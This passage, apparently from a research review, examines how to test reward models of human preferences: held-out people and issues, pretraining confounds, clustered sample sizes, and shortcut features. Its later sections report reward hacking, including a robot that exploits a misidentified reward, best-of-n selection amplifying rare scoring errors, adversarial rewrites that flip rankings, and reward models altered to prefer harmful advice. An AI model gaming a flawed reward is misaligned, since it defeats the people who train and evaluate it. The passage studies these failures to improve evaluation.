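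Accuracy on withheld subjects was highest for security (71.2%) and religion (68.0%) and lowest for economic values (46.3%) and a set of questions about national priorities (42.2%). Also removing demographics from the profile lowered average accuracy to 54.8%. The model did worse where people's answers varied more, so some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from consensus rather than from information about the person.

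A score such as 57.4% is hard to judge without knowing how consistently people answer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured this by asking the same people twice. An AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants then took several surveys and repeated them two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 read the material about each participant and predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

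The last column of the table shows how far each method gets from the most common answer to the participants' own consistency:

$$\text{share of gap} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3}$$

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
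| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The share of the gap is more informative than the ratio of 72.8 to 79.5 because it counts only what the model gets right by using information about the person. The ratio is 92%, but always predicting the most common answer would already score 75% on that measure.

A perfect model could match participants' answers more often than participants match their own, so self-consistency isn't quite a noise ceiling. Agreement between annotators isn't one for the same reason. If all the questions were yes-or-no and everyone were equally consistent on each, a perfect model could reach 88.4% accuracy when a person's two answers match 79.5% of the time.

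Park and colleagues took more care than most to keep the answers out of the model's input. They removed the questions they tested on and those that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions. Even so, they estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Some of these inferences don't involve values. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

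The study also shows how much a model gains from seeing other people's answers to the same question. Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, got 69.0% right from the interviews and surveys alone, and 75.2% after training on other participants' answers to the target questions. The 6.2-point difference is an estimate of how much accuracy drops when a question is new and everything else stays the same.

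Interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict what people did with money. In five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. If the model had learned values that guide people across situations, the interviews should have improved these predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how people act on those values when something is at stake.

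Low accuracy on a new issue may also occur because people's opinions on different issues are only weakly related, as the surveys of American voters suggest. The contrast between religious and economic questions fits this explanation, since answers about religion are closely related and language models detect those relationships.

### Pretraining as a rival explanation

As with countries, an issue that is absent from the preference data may still be covered in the pretraining text. That text contains arguments for and against euthanasia, descriptions of who supports it, and often published survey results. A reward model that predicts people's choices on euthanasia may have learned a value from their choices on other issues, or the underlying language model may already have learned from pretraining how people choose on euthanasia.

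Clymer and colleagues found signs of the second explanation. Their baseline was the language model before any reward training, which picked whichever response it rated more likely as text. The trained reward models tended to succeed and fail on the same tests as this baseline, with a correlation of 0.7. They matched the baseline's choices on 70% of the test pairs but picked the right answer on only 66% on average.

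The researchers therefore proposed a measure that subtracts what the language model could do beforehand:

$$\text{differential elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training} - \text{accuracy before training}}{\text{accuracy after training on the new material itself}}$$

Suppose the untrained model ranks 75% of pairs about euthanasia correctly, training on other issues raises this to 80%, and training on euthanasia itself would raise it to 90%. Differential elicitation is then 5 divided by 90, or about 6%, although the 80% alone would suggest successful generalization. In Clymer and colleagues' extreme tests, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 7% on this measure. Much of the apparent transfer between tasks was therefore present before the reward models were trained on any preference pairs.

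This subtraction depends on how the researcher gets answers from the model that wasn't trained on preferences. Picking the more probable response is a crude method, and a good prompt might bring out more of what the model has already learned. Preference training would then account for even less of the performance.

Kim and Lee checked for a narrower problem, that the language models might have memorized the survey's published results. The models had no pretraining text from after September 2021, so they are unlikely to have been trained on results from the 2021 survey. If memorization had inflated accuracy in earlier years, the predictions for 2021 should have been worse. They were slightly better for single missing answers, and about the same for missing years and for questions absent from every year. This is good evidence against memorized results. It doesn't rule out that the models had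 learned about the issues more generally from other text, since Americans had been arguing about most of them in print for decades.

A developer who only wants accurate predictions on euthanasia has no reason to mind if they come from pretraining. But a developer who concludes that the preference data taught the model people's values will expect equally accurate predictions on issues nobody has written about, and the test gives no reason to expect that. A model that learned from old text how people divided over an issue will also keep predicting that division after opinions have changed.

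An issue that arose after pretraining would separate the two explanations most cleanly. For example, a researcher could train a language model whose pretraining text ended in 2019 on people's choices about older issues, then test it on their choices about COVID-19 vaccine requirements. The same model without this training would serve as the baseline. The model would still be somewhat familiar with the issue, because its pretraining text would include arguments about school vaccination rules. Each new language model would also need a new test issue, since its pretraining text would cover the old one.

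## Holding out people and issues at the same time

The hardest test on the grid is predicting Ben's choices on euthanasia, because the training data contain none of his choices on any issue and no one's choices on euthanasia. A reward model can do well when only the person or only the issue is new but still fail when both are, because it may rely on different information in each of the easier tests.

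Suppose half of all people lean toward liberty and half toward safety, and the response favoring liberty is popular on half of all issues and unpopular on the rest. The table shows the chance that a person picks the liberty-favoring response.

| | Issue where liberty is popular | Issue where liberty is unpopular |
|---|---|---|
| Person who leans toward liberty | 90% | 50% |
| Person who leans toward safety | 50% | 10% |

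Suppose a model has stored only the average choice on each training issue and the leaning of each training annotator. On drug policy, a training issue, 70% of people pick the response that favors liberty. The model predicts that Ben, a new annotator, will do the same, and this prediction is right for 70% of new people. Ana, a training annotator, picks the liberty response 70% of the time across all issues, so the model predicts that she will also pick it on euthanasia, a new issue. Over many known people and new issues, such predictions are also right 70% of the time. For Ben on euthanasia, the model has neither an average for the issue nor a leaning for the person. Over all people and issues, the liberty response is picked half the time, so the model's prediction is no better than chance.

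The model also scores 70% on known people and known issues, because the best prediction is right 90% of the time in two cells of the table and 50% of the time in the other two. Accuracy is no lower than on a random split when only the people or only the issues are new, but it falls by 20 points when both are new. Adding the separate losses therefore doesn't give the combined loss.

A better model could get back to 70% by inferring Ben's leaning from a description of him or from his answers on other issues, or by inferring from the text of the question that legal euthanasia is popular. The result of a test where both the person and the issue are new therefore depends heavily on what information the researcher gives the model about each.

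Testing on new people and new issues together matters most for models that personalize. An ordinary reward model doesn't distinguish between people, so a new issue is about as hard for it whether or not the person was in its training data.

### New users and new products

Online shops and streaming services have the same grid, with users as rows and items as columns. Recommender-system researchers call the lack of data on a new user or item the cold-start problem. *Cold-start recommendation through granular association rules* (2013) reports separate tests for new users, new items, and new users with new items. The combined test was the hardest because, according to the paper, it had the least information. The test with new users was harder than the one with new items.

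*A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that newer recommendation systems built on language models did much worse with new items than with new users. The study measured how often the item a user chose next was among the system's ten recommendations. On Amazon toy reviews, a system called OneRec scored 0.080 for familiar users and 0.060 for new users, who each supplied between one and ten past choices. For toys absent from training, it scored 0.004.

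Much of this failure occurred because OneRec has to generate a learned code for each toy, and the codes of new toys never appeared in training. A simpler system that uses titles scored 0.042 on familiar toys and 0.031 on new ones, because its language model could already process the words. Reward models also take issues as text, so they should fail less abruptly than OneRec. The new-toy figures are rough because they rest on only 48 toys, compared with 1,942 new users in the other test.

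Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested new users and new items separately, so their results don't show what happens when both are new. In *FELRec* (2022), the "new items" test includes both familiar and new users, so a single score combines the results for both groups.

Splitting data by date shows how often new items come up in practice. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation*, Dong, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained on earlier choices and tested on later ones across five kinds of product. Items with no training data made up between 32% (restaurants) and 91% (news articles) of the test choices. However, they tested only users who were in the training data. Chatbot developers could use the same kind of split to measure how often users raise issues that the preference data don't cover.

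### Pairs of proteins

Biologists have a similar problem when they predict whether two proteins interact. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted test pairs into three classes by whether the training data contained both proteins, one, or neither. The performance of seven prediction methods on yeast and human data differed significantly between the classes. Part of the reason is that some proteins appear more often in interacting training pairs than in non-interacting ones. A method can learn this tendency for each protein without learning what makes two proteins interact, much as the model in the example stored each person's leaning.

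A random split almost never tests the harder classes. In Park and Marcotte's random splits, the training data contained both proteins for more than 99% of test pairs. But of the 241 million possible pairs of human proteins, well-established interaction data cover both proteins in only 19.2%, one protein in 49.2%, and neither in 31.6%.

*Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* describes a later method that had an AUC of 0.82 on a random split of the yeast data and the same AUC when both proteins were familiar. The AUC fell to 0.62 with one new protein and 0.61 with two, so a single new protein accounted for nearly all of the drop. In the example with Ana and Ben, by contrast, accuracy fell only when the person and the issue were both new. Since either pattern is possible, researchers have to measure the combined case directly.

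Park and Marcotte recommend reporting a separate score for each class. They count four classes when the two halves of a pair are different kinds of things, such as a drug and a protein. People and issues are also different kinds of things, so the four classes are the four cells of the person-by-issue grid.

How much each cell matters depends on how developers use the model. A chatbot may have millions of users but only a few thousand annotators, so almost every user is a new person. If 30% of conversations on contested matters concern issues that the preference data don't cover, nearly all of that 30% falls in the cell where both the person and the issue are new.

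### What researchers still supply

Two survey studies described earlier tested new groups on new questions. Cao and colleagues gave their models the name of a withheld country and the text of a new question, while Suh and colleagues gave theirs a description of an unseen group. Training helped in both studies, but Llama3-8B-Instruct, one of Cao and colleagues' models, kept most of its gain when the prompt named the wrong country. In both studies, the models predicted averages over many people rather than one person's choices.

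Studies of individuals supply more. Bakker and colleagues' reward model, for example, had each participant's written opinion on the question itself.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) proposes a test in which a language model predicts a respondent's answers to withheld survey questions. The prompt contains a demographic profile, the respondent's answers to other questions, and the share of the population that gave each answer to the withheld ones. For each withheld question, at least one of the other questions measures something closely related. In Ben's case, the prompt would supply both his leaning and the average for euthanasia, so the test measures whether the model can combine them. Researchers couldn't run the test in this form on an issue that nobody had polled, because the population's answers wouldn't exist.

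Wang and colleagues, who withheld whole subjects from people's profiles, supplied less, because their model didn't get the population's answers to the target questions.

Tests of personalized reward models usually give the model a few choices from each new user and withhold users but not issues. In Bose and colleagues' tests of *LoRe*, a pair counts as unseen for a new user if it isn't in that user's own adaptation set, even though other users may have judged it in the training data. This can't happen in PRISM, where no two participants judged the same prompt, but many participants discussed the same issues. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports results for seen and unseen users and averages them into an "overall" score. This average doesn't show how well a model does on either group. For example, a model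 with 71% on seen users and 59% on unseen users would get 65% overall.

Some test sets include cases where both the person and the text are new, but don't separate them from the other cases. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested their model only on new texts, but with a mix of familiar and new annotators. Reporting results for the new annotators separately would test the model on new people and new texts together, though the texts could still concern familiar issues.

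### Counting people instead of pairs

A large set of test pairs can come from a small number of people. Raj's test of a reward model on PRISM, for example, used 5,402 pairs from 278 held-out participants, or about 19 each. If the model predicts some people better than others, a second pair from the same person adds less information than a pair from someone else.

Medical researchers face this problem when they assign whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. Their standard correction is the design effect, which *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines as

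$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The number of observations per cluster, here pairs per person, is $m$. The within-cluster correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. For pair accuracy, it measures how much the model's chance of being right differs from person to person. Dividing the number of pairs by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative.

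With an assumed correlation of 0.05, the design effect for the PRISM test is 1 + 18.4 × 0.05, or about 1.9. The 5,402 pairs then give about as much information as 2,800 independent pairs. The 95% margin of error around the model's 64.0% accuracy grows from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

Even a correlation of 0.05 implies sizable differences between people. At 64% accuracy, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.23. Five percent of that is 0.0115, giving a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The model's long-run accuracy would lie between roughly 53% and 75% for about two thirds of people.

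The formula assumes that everyone supplies the same number of pairs. If they don't, the most active people have more influence on the result, and the effective sample shrinks. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version for unequal clusters:

$$D = 1 + \left[(CV^2 + 1)\bar{m} - 1\right]\rho$$

$CV$ is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, $\bar{m}$. If $CV$ were 0.5 in the PRISM test, the design effect would be about 2.2 and the effective sample about 2,500.

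As with training data, spreading the same number of comparisons over more people makes them more informative. One task in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) uses 5,755 comparisons from 1,151 people. Each person made exactly five, so the equal-size formula applies. With the same correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.2 and the whole dataset is worth about 4,800 independent comparisons. The researchers split the data by person 20 times, each time testing on 15% of respondents, or about 173 people. Repeating the split makes the result depend less on any one split, but it doesn't add people to the dataset.

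The effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by the within-person correlation $\rho$, however many pairs each person supplies. *One Adapts to Any* uses a version of the Reddit summary data with 40 annotators, each of whom supplied about 3,750 pairs, and holds out 20 of the annotators as unseen users. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the tens of thousands of pairs from those 20 people are equivalent to at most 400 independent pairs.

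### Issues and countries are samples too

Recruiting more people reduces the uncertainty about how a model performs on the issues in the test, but not about how it would perform on other issues. The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this problem for language experiments in 1973. If people read one set of words more slowly than another, the cause may be a few unusual words, and testing more readers won't rule this out. Building on Clark's argument, Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) say that researchers should treat the words or sentences they use as a sample, as they do with participants, because no experiment can include every possible one.

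A test that allows for variation between people or between items, but not both, can badly mislead. Forster and Dickinson simulated such tests in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, the tests reported nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should have. A test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate could therefore have a 50% rate.

For the same reason, results from eight African countries are limited evidence about withheld countries in general. Suppose a model loses an average of 3 points across eight withheld countries, with a standard deviation of 6 points between countries. The 95% confidence interval for the average loss runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 8. Surveying another 100,000 people in those eight countries would hardly change it. Even this interval assumes that the countries are independent draws from all countries, but Cao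 and colleagues' African set includes four Arab states, which probably resemble each other.

A single block of questions is even weaker evidence. Cao and colleagues' roughly 60 new questions are a reasonable sample of political questions, but they cover only one subject, so a researcher can't use them to estimate how much the result would vary between subjects. Their finding that most of the models lost more performance on new questions than on new countries might therefore be specific to politics.

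One objection to Clark's argument is that researchers rarely choose items at random, so treating them as a random sample may be wrong. Schuurman (2011) summarizes a similar reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who argue that careful matching and counterbalancing greatly reduce the bias. Counterbalancing means using each item in every condition. A researcher can do this with issues by holding out each one in turn, so that the same preference pairs about euthanasia serve once as familiar material and once as new. The difference between the two scores then can't come from euthanasia being harder to predict than other issues. But the drop in score may still vary by issue, so a general claim requires many issues.

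### Building and analyzing a doubly new test

Withholding both people and issues uses up a lot of data. If a researcher withholds 20% of the people and 20% of the issues from an evenly filled grid, 64% of the pairs remain for training, minus a few to test known people on known issues. Another 16% cover new people on known issues, 16% cover known people on new issues, and only 4% cover new people on new issues. In a dataset the size of PRISM, with about 57,900 pairs, that 4% would be about 2,300 pairs.

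Rotating the split makes better use of the data. The researcher divides the people into five sets and the issues into five sets, then trains 25 models, one for each combination of a withheld set of people and a withheld set of issues. Each person-issue pair is then tested exactly once by a model trained on neither that person nor that issue.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher can resample people and issues together:

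1. Draw people at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the number drawn equals the number in the test.
2. Draw issues in the same way.
3. Weight each pair by how often both its person and its issue came up. If Ben came up twice and euthanasia three times, each of his choices on euthanasia counts six times. A pair counts zero times if either its person or its issue didn't come up.
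4. Calculate the accuracy, repeat the process several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Raj resampled people 4,000 times and got an interval of 7.59% to 9.42% for the 8.58% reduction in rating error. The interval also accounts for variation between prompts, because each PRISM participant wrote their own, but not for variation between issues, because many participants share the same ones.

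The difference can be large. The table assumes 64% accuracy, with standard deviations of 11 points between people and 6 points between issues. Everyone judges the same number of pairs on every issue.

| People | Issues | Pairs | Standard error, allowing for people only | Standard error, allowing for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 600 | 10 | 12,000 | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |
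| 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |

Doubling the number of people doubles the cost of collecting the data but barely reduces the full standard error. Spreading the original 6,000 pairs over 20 issues instead of 10 reduces that error by about a quarter.

Resampling works poorly with only a handful of issues or countries, because so few can't give a reliable estimate of how much issues or countries vary. With eight countries, it is better to publish all eight results. The numbers of people and issues always belong next to the accuracy, as in "64% on 6,000 pairs from 300 people and 10 issues".

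## What held-out accuracy cannot show

A reward model may accurately predict new people's choices on new issues by using a shortcut that works for all the people and issues in the test. Including enough of both to give a narrow margin of error does not rule this out. The model may also fail once a developer uses its scores to train a chatbot, because the chatbot can learn to write responses unlike any in the test.

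### Shortcuts that hold in every test

The shortness model keeps its 82% accuracy even on new issues if one chatbot wrote all the responses and kept the liberty response shorter as often as in training. The same is true in every country where people choose on the basis of liberty. Holding out more people or issues can't expose this shortcut, because it comes from how the chatbot writes.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration with simulated robots. For each of three tasks, they defined a correct reward and used it to generate about 52,000 preferences between recorded robot movements. They trained a reward model on these preferences, tested it on held-out pairs, and then trained a robot to maximize the model's scores. For comparison, they trained another robot on the correct reward.

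| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements brought the spoon to the mouth from in front of the face. The reward model learned to give higher scores the further back the spoon went, and on those recordings its scores agreed well with the correct reward. The robot then learned to move the spoon toward the back of the person's head, and even behind it. The reward model gave this robot an average score of 277, compared with 124 for the robot trained on the correct reward. The robot had succeeded in maximizing the reward model's scores, so the fault lay in the reward model.

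Tien and colleagues call this combination of accurate prediction and poor behavior "reward misidentification." In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the robot's behavior but raised held-out accuracy only slightly, so someone looking only at accuracy could easily have missed the improvement.

### Changing the responses

A researcher can rewrite responses so that a shortcut no longer predicts people's choices. The scores should barely change when a rewrite alters the length, tone or wording but keeps what people care about, and they should change when it alters only what people care about. For the cannabis question, a researcher could pad a two-sentence response supporting legalization to six sentences without adding an argument, and separately rewrite the original to support prohibition in two sentences.

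| | Longer, same position | Same length, opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty model | score stays | score falls |
| Shortness model | score falls | score stays |
| Majority-view model | score stays | score falls |

Both rewrites are necessary, because a model that gave every response the same score would pass the first test. Even together, they can't distinguish the liberty model from the majority-view model on drug policy, since both models score the position a response takes and ignore its length. Distinguishing them requires testing on an issue withheld from training.

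Rewrites can also change more than the researcher intended. Some people dislike padding, and if padding a response makes them prefer the other one, a lower score for the padded response is correct. The safest approach is to have people judge the rewritten pairs too.

In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers searched for rewrites that would reverse a reward model's ranking of two responses. They used pairs from HH-RLHF's harmlessness test set that the model had ranked correctly. In one test, they found the five words or word fragments in each response that most affected the scores and had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping if the ranking flipped. In another test, they added a warning to the preferred response and an endorsement to the rejected one, trying up to five pairs of phrases.

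| Reward model | Correct before rewriting | Of these, reversed by rewording | Of these, reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

The larger Skywork model ranked only 36.5% of all pairs correctly both before and after the search for a rewording that would reverse the ranking (0.619 × 0.59). These figures are close to the worst case because the search targeted each model's weak points. Ordinary rewording would probably reverse far fewer rankings. The search also skipped pairs the model had ranked wrongly, so it doesn't measure how often rewording would correct a mistake.

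Some of the reversals may be reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks to feel better became a breezy one that opens with "Wow", which a reader could well like less. A warning that a response may be harmful also gives the reader a reason for caution, even though the rest of the response is unchanged.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's scores by rewriting the responses. It trains a language model to compare two responses and name a behavior, such as confident wording, that might explain why one scored higher. Another language model then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

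Across three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed in both directions. If the rewrites had moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would have passed. Yet the same explanations predicted which response the reward model had scored higher 82% to 92% of the time. So many explanations predicted the reward model's choices without naming anything that reliably changed its scores. A reward model can likewise predict people's choices from features that don't cause them.

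For one of these reward models, He and colleagues identified six features that raised scores without clearly improving the response:

- padding
- polished language
- repeating the user's own details
- mentioning loosely related uses
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

They then trained the reward model further on pairs in which the rejected response had gained one of these features. Its accuracy on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on targeting the six features.

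### Centaur and its critics

The dispute over Centaur, a model of human choices in psychology experiments, shows how well a model that relies on a shortcut can do on held-out tests. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of the language model Llama fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur reads a description of the experiment and a participant's choices so far, then predicts the next choice.

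Centaur predicted the choices of participants held out of training better than models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, or moved to a new domain. It did well on six further kinds of experiment that were absent from training, including moral decisions and economic games. On the person-by-issue grid, these tests would cover both new people and new issues.

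Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed parts of Centaur's input. Centaur still beat the specialized models without any description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the participant's earlier choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in successive choices.

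A pattern such as repeating the previous choice can hold in every split. If people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, a model that always predicts repetition is right 80% of the time without using any information about the options. New participants also repeat their choices, and people in a new experiment may too.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. Centaur's usual input is the instructions and a written record of what the participant did.

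| Input given to Centaur | Tasks on which it beat the specialized models |
|---|---|
| Record without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Record with a misleading instruction | 4 of 4 |
| Choices alone | 2 of 4 |

Centaur still predicted people's real choices when the misleading instruction was to always output the letter J. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. They also found that Centaur did significantly better with its original input than under any of the three changes, so it made some use of the information they removed.

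The result with choices alone is the strongest evidence for a shortcut, because that input contains nothing about the task. The result with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence, because Centaur is meant to predict what participants do, and in the record they chose other letters. After a few such choices, the best prediction is that the participant will keep ignoring the instruction. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which reconstructs both sets of critics' tests, likewise notes that the misleading instruction contradicts the task but removes no information.

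Centaur's creators did not respond to Live Science's questions before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that the critics had not refuted the broader research program. They had tested only four tasks, and Centaur still did best with its full input. Burr thought they had nevertheless shifted the burden of proof.

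People do repeat themselves, so a model that uses this pattern can predict them well. The critics' results don't refute Centaur's success with new participants, but they show that such success is weak evidence that a model represents the reasons for people's choices. Preference data could contain similar patterns. For instance, if the interface always showed the responses in the same order, a personalized reward model could predict Ben's choices from his habit of picking the first response.

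### When a reward model steers a chatbot

A held-out test measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses. Developers then use the model to select or shape new responses, which can give a rare error much more influence.

Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, with one exception. It gives an extremely high score to any response containing a certain odd phrase, which appears in one response in a thousand, always a bad one. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the fault lowers pair accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Now suppose the developer has a chatbot write $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that the winner contains the phrase is

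$$1 - 0.999^n$$

This is 1.6% with 16 responses and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because the chatbot can learn to write the phrase every time.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, describe this as amplifying a reward model's errors instead of averaging over them. They add that preference data usually cover only a limited part of what a chatbot could write, and do not directly constrain the scores outside that part. To address this, they train several preference models on the same data and have language models search for pairs of responses on which the preference models disagree, so that people can judge those pairs. They acknowledge that this method misses errors that all the preference models share.

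A reward model can also have a serious fault that has little effect on its benchmark average. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful examples. Two of the altered models preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of held-out pairs, yet their benchmark averages fell by less than 5.5 points. They still outscored an unaltered reward model built on a different language model.

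Many tests also give a model information that it lacks when it is used to produce behavior. Musslick (2025) distinguishes predictive from generative performance in models of human behavior. A model may accurately predict a person's next choice from their real previous choices but fail to produce a plausible sequence of choices on its own. Similarly, a reward model in a held-out test scores two finished responses, while some methods of steering a chatbot require it to score an unfinished one.

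### Accuracy and output in personalized chatbots

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested one of these methods, reward-guided decoding. At each step, the language model proposes likely next words, the reward model scores the text with each one added, and the system picks the word with the best combined score. Rezk and colleagues chose this method because training a separate chatbot for every user would cost too much.

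They built a dataset from researchers' abstracts and the titles that the same researchers gave their papers. In each preference pair, the preferred title is the researcher's own, and the rejected one belongs to a similar paper by someone else. The system then writes its own title for the abstract. A measure called ROUGE-1 compares its words with those of the real title, with higher scores for more overlap. These are the results with a 7-billion-parameter language model:

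| Method | Pair accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | none | 45.5 |
| *LoRe* | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Shared reward model, scores averaged over the text | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| No reward model, retrieved examples in the prompt | none | 48.9 |

The shared reward model was 19 points more accurate than *LoRe*, but the titles written with it were no better. Across methods, the Kendall correlation between accuracy and ROUGE-1, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from −0.15 to −0.11, depending on the size of the language model. On the Reddit summaries, Rezk and colleagues compared a reward model's accuracy with the accuracy of the combined score that guides the writing, and even these had a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31.

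Scoring titles with the same reward model that guided their generation can't reveal this problem. The shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only half a point.

*LoRe* and the shared model may have tied partly because neither steered the titles much. Both sets scored about the same as titles written without a reward model. The version with averaged scores is stronger evidence, because it clearly changed the titles and made them worse despite its 84.7% accuracy. That accuracy may also have had little to do with personal taste, since a reward model could often reject the wrong title because it didn't fit the abstract.

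These results apply only to reward-guided decoding. When a developer selects among finished responses, the reward model does the same kind of ranking as in the test, so its accuracy should matter more. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) compared a broad range of reward models and found that better ones led to better-aligned language models. Accuracy can therefore help developers choose between good and bad reward models, even if it does not reliably predict how a particular system will behave.

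Bose and colleagues reported that *LoRe* beat a shared model by 10 points for new PRISM participants, a gain that looked surprisingly large. Rezk and colleagues also report that the released code doesn't reproduce it. In their own experiment, on a subset of the test data, the shared model scored 77.9% and *LoRe* 66.0%.

### What a failed test shows

Held-out tests are still worth running because researchers can reuse the same human choices to test any number of reward models. Testing a chatbot's behavior, by contrast, requires new responses, and usually new human judgments, each time the chatbot changes. Held-out tests are also necessary, because a developer has little reason to trust a reward model to improve a chatbot's responses about euthanasia if it can't rank ordinary responses on that issue.

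A reward model that predicts choices well in one new country could still fail in the next, so its success does not show that it generalizes to every new country. Poor predictions in a single country would disprove that claim, if the test had enough people and issues to rule out chance.

Failing a held-out test is often stronger evidence about whether a model learned people's values than passing one. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to have learned the value behind people's choices or a shortcut. A model that learned the value would pass a test on a new issue 95% of the time, and a model that learned a shortcut would pass 60% of the time, because shortcuts often keep working. A pass then raises the probability that the model learned the value from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. If the researcher also rewrites the responses in the test, and this cuts the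 chance that a model with a shortcut passes to 20%, a pass raises the probability to 83%.

A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the value if people may not follow that value on the withheld issue. If a model with the value would pass the original test only 70% of the time for this reason, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the value only to 43%. Training a second model on the withheld issue can show whether people's choices there are predictable, but not whether they come from the same value. Whatever caused the failure, the developer still learns that the first model's scores are unreliable on that issue.

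## Which splits are missing from current practice

The data limit which splits researchers can use to test a reward model. They need to know who made each choice to hold out a person, where each annotator lives to hold out a country, and what each conversation is about to hold out an issue. Most current reward model benchmarks record none of this.

### What benchmarks and datasets record

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct response and three wrong ones. The largest parts test whether a reward model can recognize on-topic answers (495 prompts), factual accuracy (475) and safe behavior (450). The rest cover mathematics, precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", and questions with several right answers. Malik and colleagues labeled responses by correctness because preferences are subjective, and they kept the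 safety questions conservative where users might disagree. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, also use correctness, with about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety.

Two newer benchmarks are about differing preferences, but neither records people's choices between responses. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used AI systems to write four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then to rewrite the prompt to ask for each style in turn. For example, one version asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the intended response out of four 49% of the time. A model could pass this test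 by matching responses to the style the prompt requests, without having learned how people differ.

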